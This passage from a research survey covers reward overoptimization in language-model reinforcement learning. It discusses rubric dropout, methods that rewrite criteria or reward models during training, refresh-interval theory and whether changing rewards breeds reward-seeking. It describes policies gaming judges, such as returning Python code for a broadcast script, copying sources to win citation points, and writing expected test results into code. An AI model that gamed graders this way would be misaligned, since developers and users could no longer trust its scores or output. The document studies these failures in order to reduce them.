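They tested dropout on models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on medical or science rubrics. A cheap judge model supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company, which cost about 20 times as much, graded answers to separate benchmark questions. Its grades gave the gold score. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%.

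Dropping 30% or 50% of the criteria left the peak about the same, at 30.9% and 31.5% respectively. The runs differed after the peak, most of all in science, where the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score had fallen from its peak by 21.5 points at step 600 without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%.

More dropout does not always raise scores. In medicine, gold scores between steps 400 and 600 averaged 28.2% without dropout, 30.1% with half the criteria dropped, and 27.7% with 60% dropped. Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria left at 60% are too few to cover everything that makes an answer good. The 60% run also stopped early, so its average leaves out the final steps, when scores tend to be lowest.

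Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, except for the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, which they ran twice. Those two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, and the single run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The 3.1-point difference between the two identical runs is as large as the largest gain from dropout in the medical experiments, so the medical gains may be due to chance. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest science model are harder to attribute to chance.

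Dropping similar criteria in groups did better than dropping criteria one by one in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Each difference alone could be due to chance, but it would be unusual for all six to be in the same direction if grouping had no effect.

No experiment has compared dropout directly with Dynalize. Dropout mainly slowed the decline in the gold score after its peak, so a team that can measure that score regularly could get nearly the same model by stopping at the peak. Dropout is more useful to a team that cannot tell where the peak is, and it adds almost no overhead because the judge already grades all the criteria in one call. Dynalize raised the peak itself, but it needs a second model to find exploits.

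### Having a model rewrite the criteria

Dropout cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric, so several methods have a language model write new ones during training. These methods differ mainly in the information the model is given.

The simplest source of new reward criteria is the policy's own responses. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. At every training step, GPT-4.1 read all the model's reports on a question, along with the searches behind them, and proposed criteria that separated good reports from bad ones. Some criteria rewarded useful facts that only a few of the reports found. Others penalized exploits, such as copying source text word for word to score well on citations. A separate set of criteria, written before training with the help of a web search, applied throughout.

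Online Rubrics (Rezaei et al., 2025) instead compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. But two responses can differ without one being better, which is Li and colleagues' main objection to both methods.

Their own method, CARE, relies on a reference answer for each prompt, which GPT-4.1 writes before training and two other models check. Each time a prompt comes up, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with the reference answer to decide whether the response meets the intent of each criterion or only its wording. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The judge added a criterion ruling out programming scripts. Any response that violates such an anti-exploit criterion gets a reward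 of zero, regardless of how it does on the other criteria.

When the judge finds no exploit, it looks for the most important remaining difference in quality and makes a criterion stricter. For example, one criterion changed from requiring "detailed examples and specific studies" to requiring at least two named studies. The revised rubric applies the next time the prompt comes up, about 94 steps later, so in a 300-step run, responses to most prompts can be scored on revised criteria only twice.

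*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy together with the model that writes the rubrics, updating both at every step. The rubric writer produces several rubrics for each question and earns a higher reward if they separate the policy's answers, cover different aspects of quality, resemble rubrics written by physicians, and help the policy improve its answers when it revises them.

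*Cooper* revises a reward model instead of a rubric. Hong and colleagues give the reward model the correct answer along with the response, so that it can recognize correct solutions in unusual formats. At each step, a simple answer-checking program picks a response it accepts as correct. A language model then rewrites that response to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original higher. The checker misses over a third of correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepts are correct, which makes them reliable examples.

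The table gives one main comparison for each method. The benchmarks differ, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Method | What leads to a change | How often | Fixed version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DR Tulu* (Shao and colleagues) | Differences among the policy's reports | Every step | Up to 2 points lower on average | |
| Online Rubrics, as re-tested by Li and colleagues | Differences between current and reference policies | Roughly once per pass over the prompts | 81.2 on InfoBench | 79.0 |
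| CARE (Li and colleagues) | Comparison with a reference answer | Each time a prompt recurs, about every 94 steps | 81.2 on InfoBench | 83.9 |
| *EvoRubrics* (Ding and colleagues), 4 billion parameters | Training of the rubric writer | Every step | 27.8 on HealthBench Hard | 36.6 |
| *Cooper* (Hong and colleagues), Qwen model | A response that the checker accepts | Every step | 29.2 on five mathematics tests | 58.0 |

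(For the fixed version of *Cooper*, the paper prints an average of 38.9, but the five scores beside it average 29.2.)

### How much of the gain comes from changing the reward

*Cooper* reports the most dramatic comparison between frozen and updated reward models. With the frozen model, accuracy on one mathematics test collapsed around step 120, while the reward climbed to nearly its maximum. With updates, the reward stayed around one half and accuracy kept rising. But a third policy, which used the answer-checking program as a fixed reward, averaged 57.5, only half a point below the policy trained with updates. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a checker that the policy could not easily fool, since using it to update the reward model was hardly better than using it directly as the reward.

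*EvoRubrics* raises a different problem, because it trained on each of its 4,000 questions only once, even with the fixed rubrics. The policy therefore had no chance to overfit the rubric for a particular question, though it could still exploit whatever the rubrics had in common. When Ding and colleagues froze the rubric writer, the policy scored higher than with the physicians' fixed rubrics but lower than with the full method, so part of the gain did not require updating the writer. A frozen writer still produces several new rubrics for every question, and averaging over them may make the reward less noisy. The same judge model also scored answers in training and in the final evaluation, so a policy that had learned what that judge scores highly would do better in the evaluation too.

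CARE has better evidence that the improvement lasts. With fixed rubrics, the policy's win rate against the GPT-4.1 reference answers peaked around step 100 and then declined. Li and colleagues trained three policies with CARE from different random seeds, and the win rate of each rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300. Results against a model not used in training also rose, from 30% to 69%.

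They also tested the two halves of the method separately. Repair alone gave stable results, but its final win rate was 23 points lower than the full method's. Raising the standard alone gave fast early gains, followed by a decline after about step 200. Repair seems to prevent the decline, while stricter criteria seem to supply most of the improvement. If so, much of CARE's advantage comes from asking for better answers rather than from closing exploits.

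The reference answers also contain information that fixed rubrics lack. Training the model only to imitate them gave a score of 82.2 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, one point higher than reinforcement learning with fixed rubrics. However, *DR Tulu* shows that a stronger model is not essential. When Shao and colleagues used the policy's own starting model to write and judge the criteria, 1,000 steps of training still raised the average score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 points using GPT models.

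Online Rubrics did not consistently beat fixed rubrics in either re-test. Li and colleagues found that it did better on a benchmark of difficult user requests but worse on InfoBench. Ding and colleagues found that it did slightly worse on HealthBench Hard with an 8-billion-parameter model (37.7 against 38.3). With a 4-billion-parameter model it scored only 8.0, against 27.8 for fixed rubrics and 23.8 for the model before reinforcement learning. A drop that large looks more like a failed run than a typical result, and there was only one run. Developers of competing methods ran both re-tests, and they had little reason to tune Online Rubrics.

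### Extra computation and growing lists

The added computation depends mostly on how many responses the extra model has to process. CARE compares only the top response to each prompt with the reference answer, and this still lengthened each training step by 41%, from 318 to 449 seconds. Dynalize calls its large penalty-writing model only once every five steps, but a smaller judge has to check all 512 responses at every step. *EvoRubrics* scores every answer against every rubric, so four answers and four rubrics per question require 16 evaluations instead of 4, plus more for the revised answers it also has to score.

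New criteria also accumulate and can overlap. Dynalize added 20 penalties in 200 steps of counselling training. Despite a check for duplicates, five of them concern unrequested explanations of why a technique works or a symptom matters. When more than one of these was active, a reply could lose half a point under each for the same habit. These deductions were large relative to the reward model's average score, which was about 1 late in training. Explaining a technique is sometimes good practice, so overlapping penalties could discourage it more than a psychologist would want.

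*DR Tulu* limits the number of criteria added during training. After each step it deletes any that gave all the responses the same score, then keeps only those whose scores vary most. A criterion that every response satisfies gives the policy nothing to learn from, so deleting it does no immediate harm. But the policy may later stop satisfying it, just as excessive length returned in the creative-writing run once the length penalty was gone.

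Favouring the criteria on which responses vary most may carry a further risk. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives these criteria more weight while keeping the rubric fixed. Its late gold score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, and it had the highest share of criteria that the weaker judge passed and the better judge rejected. They suggest that responses vary most on the criteria that the policy is currently learning to exploit. *DR Tulu* may avoid this problem because it keeps adding new criteria, including ones that penalize exploits, but Shao and colleagues did not test the selection rule separately.

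### When the judge is wrong

A model that writes criteria can mistake a good response for an exploit. Li and colleagues measured how often this happens by having two stronger models review every decision made by the part of CARE that repairs exploits. When the reference answer was available, both reviewers agreed with the original judge's detection 95.2% of the time. When the original judge had worked without one, they agreed only 65.3% of the time, and both rejected 17.6% of its detections. Human reviewers of 200 cases agreed at similar rates, 99.1% and 67.1%.

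Repairing rubrics unreliably can be worse than leaving them unchanged. A policy trained with rubrics repaired without reference answers scored 77.4 on InfoBench, compared with 81.2 for fixed rubrics. The rule that sets the reward to zero makes these errors more harmful, since one wrong criterion can cancel the reward for a good answer. Yet removing the rule also lowered scores, because responses could then make up for an exploit by doing well on other criteria. The rule therefore helps only if the judge is usually right.

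CARE is also limited to tasks where developers can get a trustworthy answer to each prompt before training starts, and for the most difficult tasks there may be no model able to write one. A fixed reference answer could also become outdated as the policy improves. Li and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the judge also turn a strength of the policy's response into a criterion. By the end of their main run, the policy won 47% of comparisons with the reference answers, so it had nearly caught up with them.

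### Improving the criteria before training

Writing better criteria before training, instead of revising them during it, avoids the extra computation at each step and the risk that a judge will add a bad criterion halfway through. It also makes runs easier to compare, because a reward of 0.8 means the same thing at step 300 as at step 10. With CARE, by contrast, the average reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, partly because the criteria had become stricter.

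*DR Tulu* suggests that the initial criteria can matter about as much as later revisions. Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed criteria over 500 steps. Using one general prompt for every question gave an average score of 54.8, barely above the starting model's 54.7. Criteria that a language model wrote for each question from memory gave 55.6, and criteria written after a web search gave 56.7. The 1.9-point gap between the general prompt and the search-based criteria is close to the gain of up to 2 points from adding criteria during training, although that gain came from longer runs.

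Fixed protection against exploits also helps for a while. Li and colleagues trained one policy with two general anti-exploit criteria added to every rubric at the start. The policy achieved between a quarter and two-fifths of CARE's improvement over ordinary fixed rubrics on InfoBench and a second instruction-following test. Its win rate began to decline at about step 220 instead of about step 100, presumably through exploits that the two criteria did not cover.

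## Is there a best interval between reward updates?

Any given training run probably has a best interval, but that interval differs between runs. If developers refresh the reward too rarely, the policy exploits an out-of-date reward. If they refresh it too often, they use labels and computation to update a reward that still works, or change the reward faster than the policy can adapt. In experiments on related training problems, intermediate intervals have mostly given the best results, but those experiments measured performance, not exploitation.

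### A formula for overoptimization

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the rise and fall of the gold score. For best-of-n selection, which means writing n responses and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest, the formula is:

gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

The gold gain is the rise in the gold score above the starting model's. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how quickly the rise slows. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b.

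Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, or about 6 nats. It then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats.

For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different form, d × (a − b × log d), with its own values of a and b. This form probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same form fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted those results about equally well.

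Gao and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a fit reward models of every size, and only b changed. A larger reward model therefore mainly delays the decline and does little to speed up the early gains. They also found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL distance, so a refresh interval measured in KL distance may carry over from a small policy to a larger one.

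They found no equally clean rule for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues pointed out this gap again in 2026. Without such a rule, developers can't easily predict how much a refresh with a given number of new labels will help.

### Adding a cost for each refresh

The formula alone can't give a best interval, because without a penalty for refreshing, another refresh would always help. The following model, which is an illustration and not a published result, adds such a penalty.

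Suppose that every refresh costs c, in the same units as the gold score, and restores the same curve from wherever the policy now is. A round that ends at distance d then gains d × (a − b × d) and costs c. Dividing by d gives:

net gain per unit of distance = a − b × d − c/d

As rounds get longer, the loss from exploitation (b × d) rises and the loss from refreshes (c/d) falls. The net gain is highest where the two losses are equal, at d = √(c/b). The table shows the results for a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 0.4, which give a best interval of 2.

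| Refresh at d = | Gold gain in the round | Gain after paying for the refresh | Net gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 (the peak) | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.42 |

Waiting for the gold score to peak loses 30% of the achievable net gain, because the score hardly rises over the last part of the round. Refreshing at 0.5 loses even more, because the refresh uses up most of each round's gain. But halving or doubling the best interval loses only a sixth of the net gain, so a rough estimate of c and b may be good enough.

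The best interval also changes slowly with cost. If a cheaper source of labels cut c to a quarter of its value, the best interval would only halve. If a refresh cost more than the gain at the peak (2.5 in this example), refreshing would not be worthwhile at any interval.

To use such an interval, developers would have to convert distance into training steps. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If a run reaches d = 1 after 100 steps, an interval of d = 2 corresponds to about 200 steps.

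### Where the model fails

The least realistic assumption is that every refresh restores the same curve. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, most of the improvement came by the end of the third round. If a falls from 1 to 0.5 in later rounds while b and c stay the same, the best interval is still 2, but the net gain per unit of distance drops from 0.60 to 0.10, and it becomes negative once a is below 0.4. Shrinking gains like these affect when to stop refreshing more than how often to refresh. If later reward models are instead harder to exploit, b falls and the interval should grow. It would double to 4 if b fell from 0.1 to 0.025.

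The model also leaves out lasting damage to the policy, such as the loss of variety that can follow a long round of training on a flawed reward. Such damage is a reason to use intervals shorter than √(c/b).

A refresh may also need a minimum amount of data. Reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, regardless of model size. Splitting a fixed number of labels into many small refreshes could therefore produce a series of useless reward models, unless developers pool each batch with earlier ones. The minimum can be lower in some cases, since Wolf and colleagues saw gains from reward models trained on only 1,000 new comparisons.

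The square-root rule depends on the best-of-n formula. With the reinforcement learning formula, the same calculation gives a best interval of c/b, so quartering the cost would also quarter the interval. The two formulas have different values of a and b, so the numbers in the table do not apply to the reinforcement learning formula. A quadratic curve can fit about as well as the logarithmic one, so existing measurements may not show which rule is more accurate.

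### When repeated retraining settles down

In the cost model, the only harm from refreshing too often is wasted resources. In practice, retraining may also cycle without converging, because each new reward model changes the responses it has to score.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this kind of cycle ends. Wolf and colleagues drew on this theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each time the bank retrains its model, it picks the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous model. Whether this settles down depends on three quantities:

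- ε measures how strongly the data react to the model. If the parameters move by a distance x, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times x.
- γ measures how sharply the loss, which is the error that training minimizes, curves upward around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data pin down the best parameters firmly.
- β measures how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

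Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model. With a factor of 0.5, seven retrainings reduce the model's distance from the stable one to less than 1% of its original value. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction can take up to 44 retrainings.

With a factor of 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the model is a single forecast between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although a constant forecast of one half would have the smallest error. A reward model could overcorrect in a similar way. If it penalised long answers too heavily, the policy would write very short ones, and the next round of comparisons might lead a new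 reward model to favour length again.

A heavier KL penalty or a shorter round of policy training should reduce ε, because the policy then changes less when the reward changes. However, the theorem can't certify an interval for RLHF, because PPO generally reacts too sharply to changes in the reward and the loss of a large neural network does not have the required shape. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, emphasizes that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of the assumptions fails.

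A stable model also may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the forecast is ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + mX + εθX. If m and ε are both 0.2, retraining settles at θ = m/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The forecast with the lowest error has θ = m/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.33, because a forecast further from ½ makes the coin more predictable. Likewise, a stable reward model is the best fit to people's judgments of its own policy's responses, but another reward model might have led to better responses.

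Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it includes data from earlier rounds. Using the earlier data also sped up convergence in their tests. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores.

### Updating after every example or after many

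Perdomo and colleagues mostly assume that each retraining is complete. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) addresses timing more directly, because it separates updating a model from deploying it. Its example is a forecast of travel time on a fixed route. A forecast of a fast trip attracts more drivers, who slow the traffic. The developers can deploy a new version after every trip (greedy deployment) or update the model on many trips before deploying it (lazy deployment). The model learns from every trip in both cases, but under lazy deployment drivers react to the old version for longer.

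Under conditions like those above, both methods converge on the stable model. With greedy deployment, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k deployments. With lazy deployment, it can shrink as fast as 1/k^α for any positive α, as long as the number of examples collected between deployments grows roughly as k^(1.1α). If α = 2, the bound falls to a quarter between the 10th deployment and the 20th, but the number of examples needed per deployment rises about 4.6-fold. Lazy deployment therefore needs fewer deployments but more data, and its intervals get longer as the model approaches stability.

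In their simulations, greedy deployment generally did better when the data changed little in response to the model, and lazy deployment did better when the data changed a lot. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes a lot in response to the reward because it is trained to follow it. By analogy, this favours fewer and larger reward updates, or a heavier KL penalty if developers want to update often. The "tanking" that Asghari and colleagues saw when they updated both models after every batch would be consistent with this, though its cause is unknown.

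The analogy leaves out the main reason for refreshing early, which is that a policy harms itself by exploiting an old reward between updates. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measure how close a model is to the stable one and do not count this harm.

### Which side adapts to the other

The results so far assume that the data respond fully to each model before the next one is deployed. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and lets the decision-maker and the people being classified each learn at their own speed.

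The paper's example is a company's spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it, so the company should choose a filter that will still work after they have adapted. If the company instead retrains the filter every few hours, while spammers change their emails once a week, an email that beats today's filter is of little use because the filter will change long before the week is over. The spammers then do best with emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted to them.

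In game theory, the side that commits first is the leader and the side that responds is the follower. Write L(s, f) for the company's loss with spam s and filter f, and R(s, f) for the spammers' loss. Zrnic and colleagues prove that the slower side becomes the leader:

- If the company updates more slowly, it ends up with the filter that minimizes L(s*(f), f), where s*(f) is the spammers' best response to that filter.
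- If the company updates faster, the spammers end up with the emails that minimize R(s, f*(s)), where f*(s) is the company's best response to those emails.

The side that adapts faster can still lose out. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on. The researchers also show that with logistic regression, a standard type of classifier, both sides prefer the outcome in which the company updates faster than people adapt, provided that people can change how they appear to the classifier but not the true answer being predicted.

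In ordinary RLHF, the policy changes at every step and the reward model only after hundreds or thousands of steps. The reward model is therefore the leader, and its developers should choose it assuming that the policy will find its weaknesses. Reversing the roles would require refitting the reward model almost completely between policy updates. Even the online schedule of Asghari and colleagues, which adjusts both models once per batch, does not do this. Zrnic and colleagues' results generally require a large difference in speed, so they offer little guidance for intermediate schedules.

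Very fast reward updates would also not guarantee good responses. The policy would settle on responses that still score well after the reward model is updated, including any that fool the people providing the labels.

### Intervals that researchers have measured

No published experiment seems to have varied only the interval between reward updates and measured exploitation with an independent judge. Ackermann and colleagues compared intervals, but another part of their algorithm changed along with the interval. The closest other evidence comes from methods that periodically update something else that guides training, but these were evaluated for performance or stability, not exploitation.

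*DYNAMIXSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the mixture of datasets used to fine-tune a language model. At each refresh, it estimates how much the model would learn from each dataset and gives more weight to the most useful ones. Refreshing every 50 steps gave the best average over ten benchmarks, ahead of refreshing every 10 or every 500 steps. With 19 datasets, refreshing every 50 steps adds about 13% to the computation, and by the same calculation refreshing every 10 steps would add about 63%. The result for 500 steps may be weak evidence about the effect of stale estimates, because a run on the smaller of the paper's two dataset collections lasts only about 5,000 steps and would have allowed just ten refreshes.

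The table shows three other experiments that tried several intervals.

| What the researchers refreshed | Score | Shortest interval | Best interval | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on five rewards for an image generator | Rating by a reward model not used in training | 3.43 (5 steps) | 3.52 (10 steps) | 3.28 (20 steps) |
| A teacher for a language model | Accuracy on science questions | 70.2% (1 student update) | 74.3% (5 student updates) | 69.3% (10 student updates) |
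| A classifier that divides up a search | Average reward of the 200 best finds, in millions | 5.26 (1 iteration) | 8.01 (25 iterations) | 6.32 (100 iterations) |

In *MARBLE* (first row), Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on five fixed rewards and periodically recalculated the weight of each. Two other scores kept out of training showed the same pattern. The small gap between 5 and 10 steps is probably noise, since the paper also reports a score of 3.45 for the 10-step setting in another comparison. The drop at 20 steps is larger.

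Zhao and colleagues also tried recalculating the weights at every step. The score fell to 3.04, and they found that this could produce visual artifacts late in training even while the average reward kept rising. They attribute this to noise, because each calculation uses a single small batch of images. The artifacts are the closest any of these experiments came to showing exploitation, and they occurred when refreshes were too frequent.

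The size of each change also mattered. In the main version, each refresh moves the weights only 30% of the way to their new values. When Zhao and colleagues moved them 90% of the way, the score fell to 2.98, a bigger loss than doubling the interval caused. A developer who wants to refresh often may therefore be able to limit the disruption by moving the weights only part of the way each time.

The second row comes from *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026). The teacher is the same network as the student, but it also sees feedback on the student's answer, such as an example of a correct solution. Training alternates between making the teacher better at using feedback and making the student imitate the teacher. Five student updates per teacher update gave the best result in all four science subjects. With ten, the method lost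 its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, averaging 69.3% accuracy against 69.8%.

*Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, Belieni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative sweep of update intervals. Several models search for high-reward objects, here 128-bit strings, and a shared classifier keeps them from searching the same regions. The researchers updated the classifier every 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 iterations. In one set of runs, each update had the same number of training steps, so less frequent updates meant less training for the classifier overall. In the other, they made the less frequent updates longer to keep the total at 8,000 steps.

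An interval of 25 was best in both sets. At an interval of 100, the classifier was equally out of date in both, but the average reward was 6.32 million with 80 training steps in total and 4.70 million with 8,000. Dall'Antonia and colleagues conclude that the harm came more from fitting the classifier too closely to old data than from the classifier being out of date. This is suggestive at best, because they used only three random seeds and the results differed widely between them. It also may not apply to reward models. Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model four times over on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

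An intermediate interval did best in all four methods, as expected from the cost model and the theory. The best intervals were 5, 10, 25 and 50, but their units are not comparable. For the first three methods, the researchers also used the best interval in their main experiments, so they may have tuned other settings to suit it. Dall'Antonia and colleagues instead updated the classifier every iteration in their main experiments.

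### A fixed schedule or a trigger

Developers can refresh the reward when they see a sign that the policy is exploiting it, rather than at fixed intervals. A fixed schedule is easier to plan, especially when people have to supply the labels. But it refreshes the reward even when it still works, and an exploit that appears just after one refresh goes uncorrected until the next.

The most direct trigger for an update is a widening gap between the training score and the gold score. Gao and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the reward model. But a fixed threshold for the gap would be unreliable. Noise in the reward model's scores creates some gap from the start. A KL penalty widened the gap at a given distance from the initial policy without lowering the gold score, so a threshold chosen for training without a penalty would trigger an update too early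 with one. Reward model scores also have an arbitrary scale, so developers would have to put the two scores on a common scale before comparing them, and again after every refresh.

Monitoring the slope of the gold score avoids some of these problems. In the cost model, the gold score is still rising by 0.6 per unit of distance at the best moment to refresh, compared with 1 at the start of the round. Refreshing only once the gold score falls is therefore too late, at least when refreshing is fairly cheap. But a slowing rise is harder to detect than a fall and requires many gold judgments.

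Developers could also refresh the reward whenever the policy has moved a set KL distance since the last refresh. This needs no gold score, and refreshes automatically become more frequent if the policy starts to change faster. However, KL distance does not reliably measure exploitation. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, and that a very small but well-targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour.

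Schedules and triggers can be combined. Baldo and colleagues look for exploits every five steps, which takes relatively few resources, but change the reward only when they find one, by adding a penalty. Meta's team similarly retrains with each new batch of labels but treats a large gap between its two reward models as a warning. Neither team compared its approach with a purely fixed schedule, so the advantage of triggers is plausible but untested.

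### Overfitting the trigger

Even if the policy never receives a gold score as a reward, the score influences training once developers use it to decide when to refresh the reward, because that decision affects which reward the policy trains on next. Repeated use can overfit the whole process to the gold score.

Chance alone can trigger unnecessary refreshes and make a policy look better than it is. Suppose developers check the gold score 100 times during a run and refresh the reward whenever the score is at least two standard errors below its expected value. Even if nothing is wrong, they should expect about two false alarms. If they also keep the version of the policy with the highest gold score, they will tend to pick one that scored well by luck. Among ten equally good versions, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard errors too high.

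The gold score's blind spots are a more serious problem because more measurements do not remove them. An exploit that lowers the gold score triggers a refresh, and the new reward may correct it, but training keeps reinforcing exploits that don't lower the score. After many refreshes, mostly these exploits will remain, so the gap will look small even if true quality has fallen. The effect is stronger when the same gold model also labels the new comparisons.

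Developers can slow this down by checking less often and by drawing new prompts for each check, although new prompts do not help if the judge has the blind spot. To find out whether the refreshes worked, they need a second measure of quality, preferably from different judges, that they have not used to decide when to refresh.

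## Can changing rewards teach a model to pursue whatever is rewarded?

Changing rewards could, in principle, teach a model to pursue whatever is rewarded. A new reward may stop a narrow shortcut from working but still favour a model that works out what each version rewards. It is unclear whether this happens in practice, because the best measurements compare one model at earlier and later stages of training, not models whose rewards changed at different rates.

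The argument runs as follows:

1. A refresh removes the payoff from shortcuts that suited only the old reward, so training stops reinforcing them.
2. A model that reasons about how the current grader will score its answer, and writes the answer to match, goes on scoring well after the refresh.
3. Over many refreshes, narrow shortcuts become rarer and the general habit becomes more common.

Pursuing whatever is rewarded is called reward-seeking, and it differs from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. In a well-known case of reward hacking, an agent steering a boat in a video game went round in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A language model might seek reward without hacking if it noticed that it could write the expected test results straight into its code, but solved the problem properly because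 it reasoned that a grader would probably catch the shortcut. A developer who keeps refreshing the reward could therefore see fewer and fewer exploits while reward-seeking becomes more common.

### What the theory predicts

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The researchers report verifying the framework empirically across several training pipelines, which supports this prediction but isn't the same as testing it.

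A simpler model in the essay *Physics of RL* shows how such a prediction can arise. It divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves with use. The better-scoring approach becomes more common, and practice on one task helps somewhat on others.

On a single task, reward-seeking can take over if it starts out scoring higher and the task-specific approach improves slowly, or if reward-seeking starts out behind but improves fast enough to catch up. Adding tasks favors whichever approach transfers better between them. In the model, even a very rare habit of reward-seeking can become dominant if there are enough different tasks. The number of tasks needed follows roughly a power law, meaning that it grows by a roughly constant factor each time the habit's starting probability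 drops tenfold.

This result assumes that reward-seeking scores higher on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The essay calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic and tests the model with simulated equations, not a language model. One commenter doubts the assumption about learning speed, because motivations specific to a task may make the best strategies for that task easier to find.

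In both works, variety mainly means training in many environments, but a refresh often changes only how the grader scores the tasks. The prediction applies to refreshes only if a policy can gain something by adapting to each version.

### A two-strategy example

A hypothetical example shows when changing rewards can teach a model to pursue whatever is rewarded. Suppose a policy mixes two strategies. The first does what the user intends and scores 0.8 under every version of the reward. The second tries to work out what the current grader rewards. It scores 1.0 if it exploits a flaw in the current version, and 0.5 if it tries an exploit that works only on another version. If it has found no flaw, it does what the user intends and also scores 0.8.

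The example uses the same idealized update as the earlier calculation from *CARE*, with η = 1, so each step changes the log odds between the strategies by the difference in their rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that biologists use the same kind of equation for competing types in a population, and that several standard learning rules approach it as their steps become very small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a noisy version of the equation for language models that learn from automatically checked answers.

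Suppose that the policy starts with 1% reward-seeking:

| Flaws in successive versions | Can the policy tell which version is in force? | Average lead of reward-seeking per step | Share of reward-seeking after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same flaw in all | Makes no difference | +0.20 | 97% |
| A different flaw in each | Yes | +0.20 | 97% |
| A different flaw in each | No, it guesses right half the time | −0.05 | 0.1% |
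| None | Makes no difference | 0 | 1% |

Reward-seeking scores 1.0 in both of the top two rows, but refreshing gives it an advantage over a fixed habit only in the second. In the first row, every version overrates long answers, so a policy that always writes long answers also scores 1.0, without reasoning about graders. In the second, each version has a different flaw, so a fixed habit works on one version and loses points on the others, while a policy that can identify the version scores 1.0 every time.

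In the third row, reward-seeking gains only if the policy identifies the version correctly more than 60% of the time. A more cautious reward-seeker that knows it can't tell the versions apart would do what the user intends and score 0.8, the same as the intended strategy. Training can't remove a strategy that scores the same as the intended one, so hiding the version may produce good behaviour without removing reward-seeking. The same is true when no version has a flaw. In both cases, the result depends heavily on how common reward-seeking was at the start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes related "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect what it becomes.

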